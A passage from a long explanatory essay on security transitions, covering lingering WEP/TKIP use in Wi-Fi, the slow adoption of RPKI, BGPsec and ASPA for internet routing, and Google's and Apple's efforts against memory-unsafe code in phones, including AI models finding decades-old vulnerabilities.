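Many owners did not switch it off. Researchers measure this by travelling with a receiver that records what nearby access points advertise. Sophos (2014) did so by bicycle in San Diego, and ISPreview (2016) reported that the security company Kaspersky had counted 31 million hotspots. *In Numeris Veritas* (Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,087 industrial networks in WiGLE, a public catalogue of such recordings. For the newest survey, *Open Challenges for Secure and Scalable Wi-Fi Connectivity in Rural Areas*, Astillo, Sengupta and Vanhoef (2026) drove through parts of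 the Philippines and India.

| Survey | WEP | TKIP |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2014 (Sophos) | 3% | not separated |
| Earlier study by Vanhoef, April 2016 | not given | 57.5% |
| Hotspots worldwide, 2016 (ISPreview) | 2.7% | not separated |
| Boston, Hasselt and Leipzig, December 2018 (Schepers and colleagues) | not given | 44.8% |
| Industrial sites, 2025 (Kampourakis and colleagues) | 6.3% | 5.8% |
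| Philippines, 2026 (Astillo and colleagues) | not given | 19.6% |
| India, 2026 (Astillo and colleagues) | not given | 13.2% |

The TKIP figures do not form a trend because the surveys measured different things. The 2016 and 2018 surveys counted only encrypted networks, and the 2018 survey checked the cipher for broadcasts, which go to every device at once. Astillo and colleagues counted all networks, including open ones, and could detect only the ciphers for traffic to individual devices, so their method gives lower numbers. The industrial figure covers networks recorded as plain WPA and probably misses those that offer both WPA and WPA2. The share also varied by city in the 2018 survey, from 28% in Leipzig to 58% in Hasselt, Belgium.

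Still, TKIP remained common more than a decade after its replacement became compulsory, and it was still available in 2026. WEP use fell much further in ordinary networks. Its 6.3% share at industrial sites is more worrying, because an attacker can recover a WEP key in seconds.

### Compatibility modes

TKIP survived mainly through mixed mode, in which one access point serves both WPA and WPA2 devices. Each device uses the best cipher it supports for its own traffic. But every device must be able to read broadcasts, so the access point encrypts those with the oldest cipher the network allows. A new laptop on a mixed network therefore has to accept TKIP broadcasts even if no old device is present.

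Some TKIP devices could not hold a TKIP key and the network's shared WEP key at once. Under an earlier migration mode, an access point that also served WEP users could make such a device use WEP for all its traffic. The device might not detect this until it had connected, and its only remedy was to disconnect and look for another access point.

Jisc's *Advisory* (2010) set out the Wi-Fi Alliance's timetable for ending mixed mode, under which new access points could not offer it after January 2014. Yet the Alliance's *Removal of TKIP from Wi-Fi Devices* (2015) still allowed mixed mode, while discouraging its use and banning TKIP-only settings from a product's main menu.

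Mixed mode also helped delay the removal of WEP and TKIP from the standard. Graham Smith (2022), in *Resolution for WEP/TKIP removal*, recalls that a proposal to delete both protocols failed in 2018, partly because mixed networks needed TKIP for broadcasts and partly because products still used both. When the committee returned to the question, Malinen (2022), in *WEP removal*, pointed out that the definition of TKIP, the stopgap built to replace WEP, refers to WEP's definition. He proposed removing WEP as a separate option but keeping parts of its text for as long as TKIP stayed.

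WPA3, the current generation, has a similar problem with passwords. Someone who records a WPA2 handshake can test password guesses on their own computer, as fast as it will run. WPA3 requires a new exchange with the network for each guess, but its transition mode lets WPA2 devices join the same network with the same password. *False Sense of Security on Protected Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) explains that an attacker can then use the older handshake to run a dictionary attack, which tries likely passwords in turn. An attacker can get that handshake even from a device capable of WPA3, by setting up a fake access point that offers only WPA2. A long random password defeats the attack, but WPA3 was supposed to protect people who choose weak ones.

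### Did TKIP keep old hardware in use?

TKIP may have prolonged the use of old equipment, because a firmware update gave owners less reason to replace it. That assumes they would otherwise have bought new equipment for better security. Forta (2005), in *WiGLE Breaks The 2,000,000 Mark*, reported that 53% of the networks then in WiGLE's catalogue did not use even WEP. People who left free encryption switched off were unlikely to pay for a better cipher. Without TKIP, many owners would probably have kept the same devices and had less protection.

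The surveys can't settle this because they record what access points offer, not which devices connect or how old those devices are. A better test would compare similar products from 2002 that did and did not get a WPA update from their makers. If owners replaced both groups at the same rate, the stopgap did not prolong the hardware's life. Access point logs could also show how many devices still need TKIP.

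According to Jisc, all Wi-Fi chipsets made since 2006 support WPA2, so nearly every access point that offered TKIP in 2026 could have used AES alone. Default settings are a likely reason TKIP stayed on, since few people change them. Astillo and colleagues suggest that people in rural areas may update their devices less often. That may be true in the Philippines, but it's a less likely cause because it doesn't explain why Hasselt had three times the Philippine share in 2018, even allowing for the different methods. The planners of 2002 had arranged for new hardware to replace the old, but the new hardware still included the compatibility setting. A firm end date for mixed mode would have removed that setting, but it would also have cut off any device that still depended on TKIP.

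## Securing internet routing one operator at a time

A household that switched its access point to WPA2 got better encryption at once, whatever its neighbours used. An operator that secures its internet routing gains less by acting alone, because the route that traffic takes depends on the choices of thousands of operators. Engineers have proposed ways to secure routing since around 2000, but operators have widely adopted only the one that checks the least.

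### How a false route spreads

The internet consists of more than 75,000 separately run networks, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. A network that holds a block of addresses announces the block to its neighbours. Each neighbour may add its own number to the front of the announcement and pass it on, so the list of numbers, called the path, shows the way back to the origin. Plain BGP cannot check whether a path is true.

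A router that receives several routes to the same block of addresses first applies its operator's preferences and then usually picks the shortest path. The preferences tend to be financial, because sending traffic through a customer earns revenue, sending it through a peer (a network that exchanges traffic for free) costs nothing, and sending it through a provider costs money. But if two announced blocks both contain an address, the router uses the route to the smaller block, however long the path.

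In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet companies to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did this by announcing a small part of YouTube's address space as its own. The announcement was meant for use inside the country, but the company's provider in Hong Kong passed it on to the rest of the world. Pakistan Telecom's announcement covered a smaller block than YouTube's own, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours.

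### Three protections

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a system of signed records about internet addresses, run mainly by the five regional registries that allocate them. The holder of a block of addresses can publish a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which states which network may announce the block and how small a part of it that network may announce separately. In a process called origin validation, other operators download these records, check the signatures on an ordinary server and have their routers drop any announcement that contradicts a record. If YouTube had published a suitable ROA, any network using origin validation would have dropped Pakistan Telecom's announcement.

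BGPsec protects the whole path. Each router signs the announcement before sending it on, and the signature covers the address block, the number of the next network and all the earlier signatures. An attacker therefore can't remove a network from the path or invent a link between two networks.

With Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), each network publishes a signed list of its providers in the RPKI. A normal route climbs from customers to providers, crosses at most one link between peers, and then descends to customers. Routers can use the lists to detect many paths that break this pattern.

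An example adapted from APNIC (2026), the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, shows how the three differ. Network 1 holds a block of addresses and buys service from network 2. The true route to the block reaches network 4 with the path "3, 2, 1". The operator of network 5, a customer of network 4, wants to capture the block's traffic.

If network 5 announces the block as its own, the announcement fails origin validation, because the ROA authorizes only network 1 to originate that block. Network 5 can instead announce the path "5, 1", falsely claiming a direct link to network 1. This announcement passes origin validation because the origin is correct. The false path is also shorter than the true one. BGPsec would stop it, because network 1 never signed an announcement addressed to network 5. ASPA would stop it too, because network 1 lists only network 2 as a provider.

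The attacker might next try the path "5, 2, 1". Network 2 really is a provider of network 1, so ASPA detects this false path only if network 2 has also published a list. APNIC notes that the longer path makes the attack less attractive. That may not help here, since network 5 is a paying customer of network 4, and most operators prefer their customers' routes regardless of length.

| What network 5 does | Origin validation alone | With BGPsec on every network | With ASPA |
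|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hold the block ("5") | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Claims a link to network 1 ("5, 1") | Passes | Stopped | Stopped if network 1 has published its list |
| Claims a link to network 2 ("5, 2, 1") | Passes | Stopped | Stopped if network 2 has published its list too |
| Leaks a true route | Passes | Passes | Stopped if the published lists cover the relevant links |

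A route leak occurs, for example, when a small network with two providers passes routes it learned from one provider to the other. Traffic between the two providers may then flow through the small network's links. BGPsec does not detect the leak because every signature is genuine.

A carelessly written ROA also weakens origin validation. If network 1's record permits smaller blocks than the network announces, network 5 can announce "5, 1" for one of those smaller blocks. There is no true route to that specific block, so routers use the false one wherever it spreads.

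The BGPsec column assumes that every network signs. A router that does not support BGPsec discards the signatures, so every network after it receives an unsigned route. Network 4 can't reject unsigned routes without losing contact with most of the internet, so network 5 can send its false route unsigned. Wi-Fi's transition modes had a similar weakness, since devices that could use the new protection still had to accept the old.

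### What signed paths add

In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) used simulations to estimate how much BGPsec and similar protocols would help if only some networks adopted them. Their map of the internet, from September 2012, had 39,056 networks and about 135,000 links, each labelled as customer or peer. They assumed that origin validation was already in place, so the attacker falsely claimed a direct link to the victim (the "5, 1" lie) and sent this claim by ordinary BGP. The simulation then calculated which route every other network would choose.

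The measure is the share of networks, excluding the attacker and the victim, that still choose a genuine route to the victim. If there are *N* networks in total and *H* of them do so, the protected share is *H*/(*N* − 2). The researchers averaged this over every possible pair of attacker and victim, about 1.5 billion pairs.

With origin validation alone, the protected share was at least 60%. The attacker has to put the victim's number at the end of the path, which makes the false path one step longer than if the attacker claimed the block directly. The genuine route is therefore shorter for many networks. Without origin validation, an attacker could announce a smaller block, as Pakistan Telecom did, and draw traffic from almost every network that received the announcement.

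The further gain from BGPsec depended on how operators ranked a signed path against cost and length. For each ranking, the researchers identified the networks that would choose the false route no matter who adopted BGPsec. The remaining share is the most that any deployment could protect. The table's last column comes from simulated attacks on 17 large content providers when about half of all networks, including those providers, had adopted BGPsec.

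| Rank of a signed path | Operators who would choose this rank | Ceiling on protected share | Minimum gain for content providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above cost and length | 10% | about 100% | 26 points |
| Below cost, above length | 20% | 89% | 9.4 points |
| Below cost and length | 41% | 75% | 4 points |

The second column comes from a survey of 100 operators, 29 of whom did not answer the question. Under the most popular ranking, BGPsec could raise the protected share from 60% to at most 75%, no matter which networks adopted it.

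The ranking matters because attackers can offer a cheaper route. In one simulated case, a web-hosting company had a signed route to its provider, Level 3, one of the largest networks. The attacker falsely claimed a link to Level 3. Cogent, another large network, received the claim from a customer and passed it on to the hosting company, since the two exchanged traffic for free. The company now had a signed one-step route that cost money and an unsigned four-step route that cost nothing. If it ranked cost above security, it would choose the false route. It could not recognize the attack from the missing signatures, since many legitimate routes had none either.

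Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack. It made deployment at the largest networks almost useless. When all 13 of the top networks and their small customers adopted BGPsec, a fifth of all networks were using it, but the protected share for those networks rose by less than 0.2 percentage points under either of the two lower rankings. Most networks reach the largest ones through paid providers, so they prefer a false route through a customer or peer.

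Ranking security first prevents most downgrades, but an operator may then have to send traffic over expensive or roundabout routes. In rare simulated cases, it also exposed networks that had not adopted BGPsec to attack. In one, a Polish network's provider switched to a longer signed route, which made the genuine path longer than the attacker's, so the Polish network followed the shorter path to the attacker.

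The results barely changed when the researchers added more than 550,000 peer links that the map might have missed. However, the main measure gives a small firm's network the same weight as a large provider's, and the attacker tells only one simple lie. The 60% baseline also assumes that origin validation is universal, which was still far from true in 2026.

### Why operators adopt or wait

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models the decision to adopt a protocol. User *i* adopts when the benefit *b*ᵢ(*A*), which depends on the set of adopters *A*, exceeds the cost *c*ᵢ. If the first adopters' benefit is below their cost, nobody starts, and the old protocol keeps its lead, as the established technology does in Arthur's model.

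Authentication has another problem. Suppose Bob verifies signatures on email and receives an unsigned message from Alice. It could be a forgery, or Alice might not sign her email. If Bob accepts unsigned messages, the signatures protect him very little, and if he rejects them, he can't receive email from anyone who hasn't started signing. He needs a trustworthy way to find out whether Alice signs.

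Some protocols avoid the problem because an organisation can benefit from them even if no one else adopts them. SSH, a secure way to log in to remote computers, spread quickly because administrators often controlled both ends of the connection. Other protocols need someone to push for their adoption. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, but in 2006 the web had fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names. HTTPS became the norm only later, after free certificates had removed much of the cost.

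A ROA gives Bob the information he lacked. Once a network publishes one, every other network can use it to identify announcements to reject, and networks without a ROA stay reachable. ASPA lists work similarly. With BGPsec, however, a missing signature might only mean that one network along the path has old routers.

In 2011, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, proposed a way to get path security deployed without relying on operators' concern about attacks. Providers that adopted it would prefer a signed path only when choosing between equally good routes. They would also sign on behalf of small customers or give them a simpler version to run. Governments or industry groups would persuade a few large networks to go first.

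In the model, a provider adopts path security if it expects its customer traffic to then exceed (1 + *θ*) times the current level, where *θ* represents the cost of adoption. In one case, two providers offered the large carrier Sprint equally good routes to the same small customer. Sprint had already adopted path security, so the provider it wasn't using adopted it too and won the traffic. Three rounds later, the rival provider adopted it to win traffic back.

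When *θ* was 5%, five content companies and five large carriers were enough to get 85% of all networks to adopt. Only 65% of paths were secure, because every network on a path must adopt to secure it. When *θ* was 50%, even 200 large early adopters got only 53% of networks to adopt, and nearly all of these were small customers whose providers had set up the simpler version for them. About a fifth of providers never adopted if it cost them anything, because they faced no competition for their customers' traffic.

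In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, Bush (2011) objected that, contrary to the model, some of the largest providers had preferred peers to customers for decades. Bush also asked whether operators would accept routing security that gave the registries power over their routes. In a reply with the same title, Goldberg (2011) said the original paper's purpose was to find the best deployment strategy for achieving wide adoption.

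A more serious difficulty in the 2013 simulations is that using security only to break ties, which makes adoption painless, gives security the lowest of the three rankings and limits the gain in protection to 15 points. The simulations also suggest starting with mid-sized carriers instead of the largest, although the largest create the most market pressure in the 2011 model. Gill and colleagues had left the effect on attacks to future work, and two of the three later wrote the 2013 paper.

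### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

RPKI spread with help from large networks. According to *RPKI* (2024), the registries began promoting RPKI in 2018, and Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites, announced full support that year. MANRS, an industry initiative, campaigned for origin validation from 2020. Gorman's *Routing Security Update* (2026) also credits service providers that require ROAs, an example of what Ozment and Schechter call a partial mandate.

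Roughly 60–65% of announced routes matched a valid ROA by April 2026, according to figures Gorman presented. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reported that the number of ROAs grew by 23% during 2025, to about 344,000.

Fewer networks check the records. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put support for origin validation at 26.6% of its measurement points worldwide, and at 61.3% in the region of ARIN, the North American registry. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no origin validation and only 12.3% had full protection. The gap makes economic sense because publishing a ROA takes little effort and protects the publisher wherever others check it, while checking protects the operator's own traffic but requires setting up software and risks dropping a legitimate route because of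 someone else's mistake.

ASPA is at a much earlier stage. The number of networks with a published provider list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025. Servillo and colleagues counted 1,314 lists in August 2026, covering under 2% of networks. By July, three of the five registries let members publish lists, and ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025) reported that all five had committed to allow this by the end of 2026. The specification by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026) was still a draft in August, at its 27th revision, although the working group had reached consensus on it.

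Few routers can check ASPA lists yet. Bruijnzeels (2026) named two open-source routing programs and a research system that could. Cisco was testing support in one of its router operating systems. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which deploying ASPA at well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%, so universal adoption may not be necessary.

BGPsec became a standard in 2017 and had no production deployment eight years later. Researchers at SIDN Labs in the Netherlands, writing in APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025), knew of no hardware router that supported it. They tested five experimental software versions, two to ten years old, and one crashed when it received a signed route from another. Servillo and colleagues still called BGPsec "essentially undeployed" in August 2026. No early adopters created the market pressure that the 2011 strategy needed.

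### Foundation or substitute?

ASPA reuses much of the system built for ROAs. Operators publish provider lists through the same registry accounts they use for ROAs, and other networks can fetch and check the lists with updated versions of the same software. Bruijnzeels describes ASPA as having the "same deployment model as ROAs", with no cryptography in the router. BGPsec reuses less. Operators can publish their routers' public keys in the RPKI, but the routers need new software, and perhaps new hardware, to sign and check each announcement.

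The argument that RPKI reduced demand for BGPsec depends on the 60% baseline. Once origin validation has blocked the easiest attacks, an operator gains less from BGPsec, and less still if it ranks cost above security, as operators commonly do. But the timing counts against this as the main explanation. Engineers had proposed signed paths years before operators began to deploy RPKI, and no operator adopted them then either. When RPKI was starting to spread, Goldberg, Gill and Schapira (2011), in *A Strategy for Transitioning to BGP Security*, told a meeting of network operators that RPKI would leave many attacks possible and that they also needed path validation, so the operators knew about these gaps.

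RPKI is therefore more a reusable foundation than a substitute that displaced full path security. BGPsec failed mainly because it gave early adopters almost no benefit. ASPA may weaken the remaining case for BGPsec by stopping many of the same false route announcements with much less burden on operators.

However, the foundation has become untidy. soBGP, a proposal from the early 2000s, let a network list all its neighbours in signed records. ASPA lists only providers, and engineers have now proposed another record for peers and customers because the missing links make partial deployment ambiguous. APNIC's *BGP topics from IETF 126* (2026) calls this "random incrementalism" and questions whether the system will keep working as more is added. It recalls confident promises about earlier routing protections that operators never adopted, but allows that vendors may be waiting for a finished ASPA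 standard.

Even if ASPA succeeds, it will fall short of high assurance. APNIC (2026) describes ASPA's results as probable, not absolute, because the signatures cover lists of providers rather than the path itself. Neither ASPA nor BGPsec verifies that packets follow the announced path.

Attackers can also disrupt routing without announcing a false route. On 20 May 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent an announcement with a malformed field. Some routers discarded the field, others passed it on, and Arista routers reset their connections. Within ten seconds the routing system had produced more than 150,000 updates, and connections failed at companies including Starlink and Disney. The announcement broke no rule that RPKI can check. Servillo and colleagues expect attackers to turn to such weaknesses as origin validation makes hijacking less rewarding.

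## Replacing memory-unsafe code in phones

Google and Apple control the operating systems on nearly all phones, so unlike network operators, they don't have to wait for thousands of other companies to adopt a protection. Their main obstacle is the large amount of old code in Android and iOS written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can give an attacker control of a device. Google has left most of that code in place and moved new work to safer languages. Apple also uses a safer language for new code, but its largest project has been to make such mistakes harder to exploit, first in software and then in its chips.

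### Two common mistakes

Suppose a C program reserves eight bytes of memory for a user's name, and the next byte records whether that user is an administrator. C doesn't check the length of the name automatically, so if someone enters nine letters and the programmer hasn't written a check, the program copies all nine and the last one overwrites the administrator byte. This error, called a buffer overflow, makes the user an administrator if the program treats any value except zero as "yes".

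In a use-after-free, a program releases a block of memory but keeps the block's address, called a pointer. The system then reuses the block for something else, such as a list of permissions. If the program writes through the old pointer, it changes the permissions.

The Rust language prevents most mistakes of both kinds. A Rust program stops if it tries to write to the ninth place in an eight-place array. The compiler also tracks which part of a program owns each block, and rejects code that could use a pointer after the owner has released the block. Like a proof, these rules cover every input, but they concern only memory, so a Rust program can still send a secret file to the wrong person.

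Rust lets programmers lift some of its rules in sections marked "unsafe", which they need to control hardware or call C code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in these sections.

### Google's record in Android

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, compared with about 70% across the industry, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share below 20% for 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not shrink merely because other flaws became more common. Google projected 36 memory-safety flaws for all of 2024.

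Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages at that point. Google worked on making it easy for Rust and C++ code to call each other instead of rewriting it all. This limited the work of migrating, since a team could write one new component in Rust without changing the components around it. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own Android developers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++.

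The difference per line of code is far larger. Vander Stoep estimated about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is based on one flaw in about 5 million lines, and Google fixed that flaw before release. Chance can't explain the gap, because even if 5 million lines of Rust contained five or six such flaws on average, the density would still be about 900 times lower than in C and C++. Some of the gap may exist because people have had much longer to find flaws in the old code.

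The unsafe sections also had fewer flaws than sceptics expected. They total about 200,000 lines, which would contain around 200 flaws at the C and C++ rate.

Google also compared rollbacks, the emergency removal of changes that cause unexpected trouble. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Hasnain, 2024) quotes Google's figure for that year, which put the rollback rate for Rust at less than half the rate for C++. For medium and large changes in 2025, it was about a quarter of the C++ rate. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review. The comparison used changes of similar size from overlapping groups of engineers, but it was not randomized. If engineers chose Rust mainly for new, self-contained components, those changes would have been less likely to break something in any language.

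Still, Rust seems to save time, which is unusual for a security measure. High assurance added about a quarter to the hours spent on LOCK's software. A manager who cares only about delivery dates therefore has a reason to choose Rust.

### Why it was enough to change new code

Google's explanation is that flaws in unchanged code become rarer with age. People find and fix them, and each year they remove roughly the same fraction of those that remain. If new code has *d*₀ flaws per million lines and the number halves every *h* years, the density at age *t* is

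*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If five-year-old code has a fifth as many flaws per line as new code, then 2^(−5/*h*) = 1/5, and the half-life *h* is 5 × ln 2 / ln 5, or about 2.2 years. The assumed factor of five lies between two figures that Google reports. Five-year-old code had 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code in a large study of open-source software, and 7.4 times fewer in Android and Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser.

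Suppose a company has written the same amount of C every year for decades, so it adds flaws as fast as it fixes them. A fifth of the flaws present five years ago survive, and they are the only flaws in code more than five years old. Because the total number of flaws stays constant, they make up a fifth of today's flaws, and the rest are in newer code. Rewriting everything older than five years would remove only that fifth, even if the old code made up most of the product. If the company instead writes all new code in Rust without rewriting the old code, four-fifths of the flaws will be gone in five years.

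The table starts with 1,000 flaws and assumes that the company adds no more.

| Density of five-year-old code, compared with new code | Half-life | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times lower | 2.8 years | 294 | 87 | 7.5 |
| 5 times lower | 2.2 years | 200 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 7.4 times lower | 1.7 years | 135 | 18 | 0.3 |

Large companies have to change programming languages gradually. Google simulated a ten-year transition to memory-safe languages in a code base that doubled in size every six years. The amount of unsafe code kept growing, but the number of memory-safety flaws had fallen sharply by the end. Android did better than the simulation, perhaps because Google was also making the old code safer, so the improvement may not be due to Rust alone.

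Much of the work in this step can be reused in a fully memory-safe system, because each Rust component can stay in place permanently.

### The flaws that remain

All these figures count flaws that somebody found and reported. An intelligence agency keeps the flaws it finds secret and may need only one. In the middle row of the table, an average of 1.6 flaws remain after 20 years, which means about an 80% chance that at least one remains. Android's kernel is Linux, which is still mostly written in C and is part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw there can defeat the protections around an app, whatever language the app is written in. Google shipped its first production kernel driver in Rust only with version 6.12 of Android's kernel.

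Reports of flaws in old code may also be rare either because few flaws are left or because the remaining ones are hard to find. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flaws are too subtle for any existing method to find. Nobody reports those, so the number of reports still declines exponentially, but after ten years 136 flaws remain rather than 40.

Records from Linux suggest that some flaws are much harder to find than others. Pebblebed published an analysis of 9,876 kernel bugs that had lasted 2.8 years on average before someone fixed them. If all the bugs had been equally hard to find, their lifetimes would have followed an exponential distribution, with a median of about 1.9 years. The actual median was one year, yet almost 20% lasted five years or more. The data leave out any bug that nobody had found yet.

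### What AI found in old code

In 2026 AI models began to find many of the flaws that earlier searches had missed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, many of them 10 or 20 years old. The oldest it had found so far was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines over a network. In 2006, when that flaw had been in the code for about eight years, Ozment and Schechter found that the rate of vulnerability reports in OpenBSD was falling.

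Another was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block belongs to, where 65,535 means no slice. An attacker can build a picture with so many slices that one of them is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a position outside the picture as part of that slice and writes beyond the reserved memory. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Leaving old code unchanged is part of what makes it safer, but programmers still change much of it.

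Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the basis of the start-up software in most servers. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, maintainers had revised the code four times, and auditors and automated tests had missed the flaw. Google's AI found it independently, so an attacker with a comparable model might have found it too. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a flaw in the kernel that Android uses, though phones don't run every part of that kernel. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that an AI system took under four hours to find four flaws, all more than 14 years old, in EPICS, control software for scientific facilities.

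These cases show that old flaws exist, but not how common they are, because the searchers often chose old and widely used programs, and a flaw from the 1990s attracts more attention than one from last month. *SoK* (2026), a survey of a decade of vulnerability records, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while reports of severe flaws that had survived ten years or more rose severalfold. If old flaws increased faster than the total, earlier searches had probably missed a larger share of the flaws in old code than in new code. A better test would be to run the same model over equal samples of old and new code from one project.

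AI may also shorten the half-life, which depends on how hard people search for flaws. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found (discussed in LWN, 2026). A company that uses AI to clear its backlog and writes new code in Rust could reduce its flaws much faster than the table suggests.

For now, repair is much slower than discovery. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 5,087 flaws reported to open-source maintainers and 629 patched, about one in eight. The fix for EDK II could take months to reach servers. *SoK* found no noticeable change in the time from report to repair, or from disclosure to attack. Google's argument for changing new code first still holds, but the old code needs more attention than the decay figures implied.

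### Flaws beneath Rust

A Rust program's safety also depends on the compiler and the standard library, a collection of routines that most programs use. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft team used AI to find several memory-safety flaws in the library. Some could affect programs that contained no unsafe code of their own. In one recurring pattern, unsafe code in the library relied on a programmer's own functions to behave correctly.

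In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic tested the Rust compiler by asking its model Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, since each failed proof might point to a bug. One result was a five-line program, all in safe Rust, that reads memory after releasing it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) traces the bug to April 2019 and mentions about 178 similar issues still open.

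This bug matters less for phones than it may seem. Someone attacking a phone usually sends it data, such as a message or an image, and can't choose the Rust source code that processes the data. The bug would help the attacker only if Google's engineers had happened to write the same odd construction. But it does mean that writing code in Rust can't be treated as equivalent to a proof.

Google's own near miss was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Scudo, the software that allocates memory on Android by default. Scudo places a forbidden region next to large blocks of memory, so an overflow crashes the program before it can reach other data. Google did not yet require other phone makers to use Scudo.

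### Apple's allocators and tagged memory

Apple built its protection around allocators. In iOS 15 it introduced kalloc_type, which gives different types of data separate areas of the kernel's memory. If a program releases a block that held a message, the system can't reuse it for permissions, so an old pointer to the block is much less useful to an attacker. Apple's engineers had to adapt the kernel's code to the new allocator, and had done so for an estimated 95% of it by iOS 16, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025). A similar allocator for apps, xzone malloc, followed in iOS 17.

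These allocators ran on phones that people already owned, but they could separate memory only in 16-kilobyte pages, so they couldn't protect a small block from another of the same type on the same page. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains how the company added this protection with new hardware, which arrived in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in 2025.

The processor gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a pointer must carry the matching tag to use the block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. When the system reuses a block it changes the tag, so an old pointer fails too. The processor checks the tag before allowing the access, and the system can stop the program if the tags don't match.

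The chip designer Arm had published the first version of this scheme in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple judged it too weak against deliberate attacks and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which came out in 2022. In the first version, for example, the processor did not check access to untagged memory, so an attacker could overflow from a tagged block into a program's global settings.

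An attacker who learns the tags can also get past the check. Processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early, and the timing of these guesses can reveal secrets. Apple's earlier protection for pointers, introduced with the A12 chip in 2018, had leaked information this way. Apple designed the new A19 chips so that tags don't affect the guesses. Researchers had shown that tags on Google's Pixel phones leaked.

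Apple directly reused its allocators, which already kept different types apart, so the new chips had to check tags only for small blocks within each type. Apple could then predict how many checks the system would need and design a chip fast enough to leave them on all the time. Without the allocators, tag checking would have been slower or covered less. Apple still had to devote processor area, speed and memory to the tags in the new chips, so older iPhones get only the software part.

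### What Apple claims against spyware

The protection targets companies that sell spyware to governments. Their attacks on iPhones link several flaws into a chain, which can cost millions of dollars to build. Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025 and tried to rebuild real chains to get past it, but none could be made to work, even with new flaws substituted.

In its own evaluation, Apple concedes that some flaws survive. If the eight-byte name and the administrator byte belong to one record, they are in the same block and have the same tag, so a ninth letter can still overwrite the administrator byte. Apple says such flaws are extremely rare and seldom enough for a complete attack.

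In spring 2026, the security company Calif built the first public attack on the macOS kernel that works despite the new protection, on a Mac with an M5 chip. Its experts used Mythos Preview and had a working exploit six days after finding the bugs, while Apple had spent five years on the defence. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the Mac, so the attack is easier than breaking into an iPhone remotely. Calif thought human expertise had been important in getting past the protection.

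That advantage may not last. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attack chains from an unreleased model, including one against Apple's Safari browser and another that bypassed Android's lock screen. Apple claims that attacks will become much more expensive, but AI is making the skilled labour in them cheaper. Tags also make flaws more expensive to exploit without removing them, and unlike Rust's rules, they provide no evidence that a piece of code is free of memory errors.

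### CHERI and the representation of pointers

An ordinary pointer holds only an address. CHERI, which researchers at Cambridge University and the institute SRI developed, adds the limits of the memory a program may reach through the pointer and what the program may do there. Moyer notes in *Codasip Protects Memory With Cheri* that this doubles the pointer's size and adds one bit, which marks the pointer as genuine. If a program tampers with the pointer, the processor clears that bit and no longer accepts the pointer.

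With CHERI, a pointer to the user's name could access only eight bytes, and the processor would block a write to the ninth. This protection doesn't rely on secret tags that an attacker could guess or steal. It can work even when the name and the administrator byte share a record, if the compiler limits the pointer to the name alone. CHERI can also isolate old C code without rewriting it, by confining a whole component to the memory it needs.

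The difficulty is existing software. Memory tags fit into unused bits of existing pointers, so most programs run unchanged, but doubling the size of pointers changes the layout of data throughout a system. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, says that existing software does not need to be redeveloped, but its owners generally have to recompile it and fix any code that assumes the old pointer size. A phone maker would need a new processor, a new version of the operating system and the cooperation of app developers at about the same time.

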